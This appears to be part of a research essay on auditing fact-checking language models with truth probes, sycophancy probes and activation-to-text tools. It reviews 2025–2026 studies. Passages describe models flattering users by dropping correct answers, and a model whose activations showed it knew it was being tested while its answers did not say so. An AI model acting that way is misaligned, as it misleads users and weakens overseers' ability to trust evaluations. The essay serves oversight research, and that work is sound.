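A probe is useful to an auditor only if it still works on claims unlike those used to fit it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three small models and found that probes carried over between sets of simple factual questions but often failed to carry over between other kinds of task. It concludes that there is no universal truth direction. Its probes predicted whether a model's own answers were correct, which may not be the same as predicting whether a claim in the prompt is true.

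Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed for the truth of statements in the prompt. According to them, the study *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had found that probes carried over well to logical variations of a statement and less well to question-answering benchmarks. To find out why, they varied the number of steps needed to work out whether a statement was true. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

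| Probe fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **"The city of Paris is in France"** (layers 4 to 10) | "The city of Paris is not in Australia" | about 0 |
| **How many of two cities are in a country** | How many of five cities are in a country | 0.57 |
| **How many of five cities are in a country** | More claims of the same kind | 0.82 |
| **Sums with one operation** (layer 25) | Simple statements about cities | 0.96 |

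An AUROC of about 0 means that the probe called nearly every true statement false and every false one true. In those early layers it had learned something about the wording, even though it seemed almost perfect on statements without "not". The problem was gone by the middle layers. The failure on counting is more worrying for fact-checking, because many political claims need counting or comparison, such as "wages grew faster than prices in three of the last five years". A probe fitted on simple facts might do no better than chance on these claims, even when the model's activations contain the answer.

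The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct instead of just presenting it, the direction for simple facts turned by almost 90 degrees. An auditor should therefore fit the probe on prompts in the fact-checker's normal format. All four models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave better.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and offered a way to reconcile the findings. They argue that a model contains many truth directions, some of which work on nearly everything and some on only one subject. Probes fitted on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on two tests that set truth against somebody's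 expectations.

In one of these tests, the model answered a science question, then switched to the answer preferred by a user who claimed relevant expertise. Ying and colleagues count the switch as a lie, and their truth probes mostly failed to flag it. The probes may have failed, or the model may really have changed its conclusion, as Shapira and colleagues' account of sycophancy would suggest, in which case it wasn't lying.

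The other test asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements, and true ones counted as lies. A probe that followed literal truth would score close to 0 here, and one that followed the user's expectations would score close to 1. These probes scored 0.55, so they did neither consistently.

A probe fitted on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so an auditor should fit probes on the most varied claims available. Even then, the probe may detect something that doesn't drive the model's verdict. When the researchers adjusted a smaller model's activations along a direction that worked on every subject, its preference for correct answers fell slightly, whereas most of the narrower directions raised it slightly.

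### A separate direction for what people believe

If a truth probe may be tracking expected opinion, an auditor can fit a second probe to expected opinion and compare the two. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) did something similar, using a probe that separated falsehoods that people in a past era believed from falsehoods of the time that they did not believe. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's, which suggests that a model can represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true".

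The angle between the two probes is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ying and colleagues found that the usual measure of it only moderately predicts whether one probe works on the other's data. A better test is to apply both probes to claims on which truth and expected opinion differ. For a fact-checking model, the opinion probe would be trained to predict the checkers' verdicts, including on claims they are known to have got wrong. If the model's own verdicts on new disputed claims match the opinion probe and not the truth probe, that would be good evidence that the model mimics the checkers.

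### Different kinds of sycophancy inside the model

Sycophancy towards a user doesn't have a single internal signature either. In July 2026, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared two kinds. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a user's false claim and then gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's opinion as its own. They fitted a probe to detect each kind and tested it on both:

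| Probe fitted on, and tested on | Gemma 3 12B (AUROC) | Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual, factual** | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| **Factual, opinion** | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| **Opinion, opinion** | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| **Opinion, factual** | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Opinion sycophancy and factual sycophancy look much alike in Gemma but largely distinct in Llama. Adjusting the activations confirmed this. In Llama, correcting for each kind separately cut opinion sycophancy to 7% and factual sycophancy to 9%, while a single combined correction cut them to 14% and 11%. An auditor can't assume a sycophancy probe that works in one model will cover the same behaviour in another.

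These probes read the activations at the end of a finished reply, after the model had given in or held firm, so they may have picked up the words of the concession rather than a hidden reason for it. Baez and colleagues had used GPT-5 to label the replies from their text alone, and a person agreed with its labels on 88% of a sample. Activations read before the model answers would be more informative for an audit. A probe that detects giving in to users would also miss a model that copies checkers' verdicts when no user has expressed an opinion.

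### Turning internal activity into text

A probe detects only what its designer trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed at Anthropic. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The training requires no labels for what is true.

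Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being tested but its answers didn't mention this. Finding such cases would also be valuable in a fact-checking audit, and an auditor could look for descriptions of what fact-checkers would say about a claim. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so a plausible description can be wrong. The researchers checked their main findings with other methods, and an auditor would have to do the same.

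In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how models work, which had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text was proving feasible, and Anthropic already based monitors of its deployed models on such tools. But the team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor should likewise use them to find leads, then follow up with tests of behaviour.

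### What a probe adds to an audit

A probe is most useful for explaining a fault that other tests have found and for choosing which claims to adjudicate. An auditor looking for errors that the model shares with its checkers could start with claims where the model and checkers agree but the probe's result differs from their verdict, and keep a random sample to estimate error rates.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models in a pair had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of data it was trained on, but between 0.64 and 0.66 on new datasets. On new data, an auditor using the detector would still find more errors than by picking claims at random, but not nearly as many as on familiar data.

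Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's answers, provided it makes different mistakes. Whether probes do so is an open question. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with written answers across 15 open models. Two models both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time in their written answers and 9.1% of the time according to their probes. This improvement came entirely from the probes' higher accuracy, because their errors were about as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). So reading a second model's activations does not by itself provide an independent opinion. The study didn't compare probes with human checkers, and an auditor would need to measure how closely their errors correlate on adjudicated claims.

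These tests require access to a model's activations. For a closed model, usually only the developer has this access, so an outside auditor would have to ask for it or for the results.

A difficulty remains because people usually label the probe's training data too. If an auditor trains the probe on the checkers' verdicts, any systematic error in them affects the probe as it does the model. Using only undisputed claims removes the wrong labels, but the truth and the expected verdict agree on those claims, so a direction that follows expected verdicts fits the labels as well as one that follows the truth.

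The auditor needs some claims that the checkers got wrong and whose answers come from an event, a calculation or an invented town. Claims that can be settled this way are mostly about figures and records. It would be sensible to fit the probe on some kinds of checker error and test it on another, because a probe can learn a particular exception without learning anything general about truth. Disputed political claims have few settled answers, so it is hard to fit a probe on them or to test whether one fitted on figures still works there.
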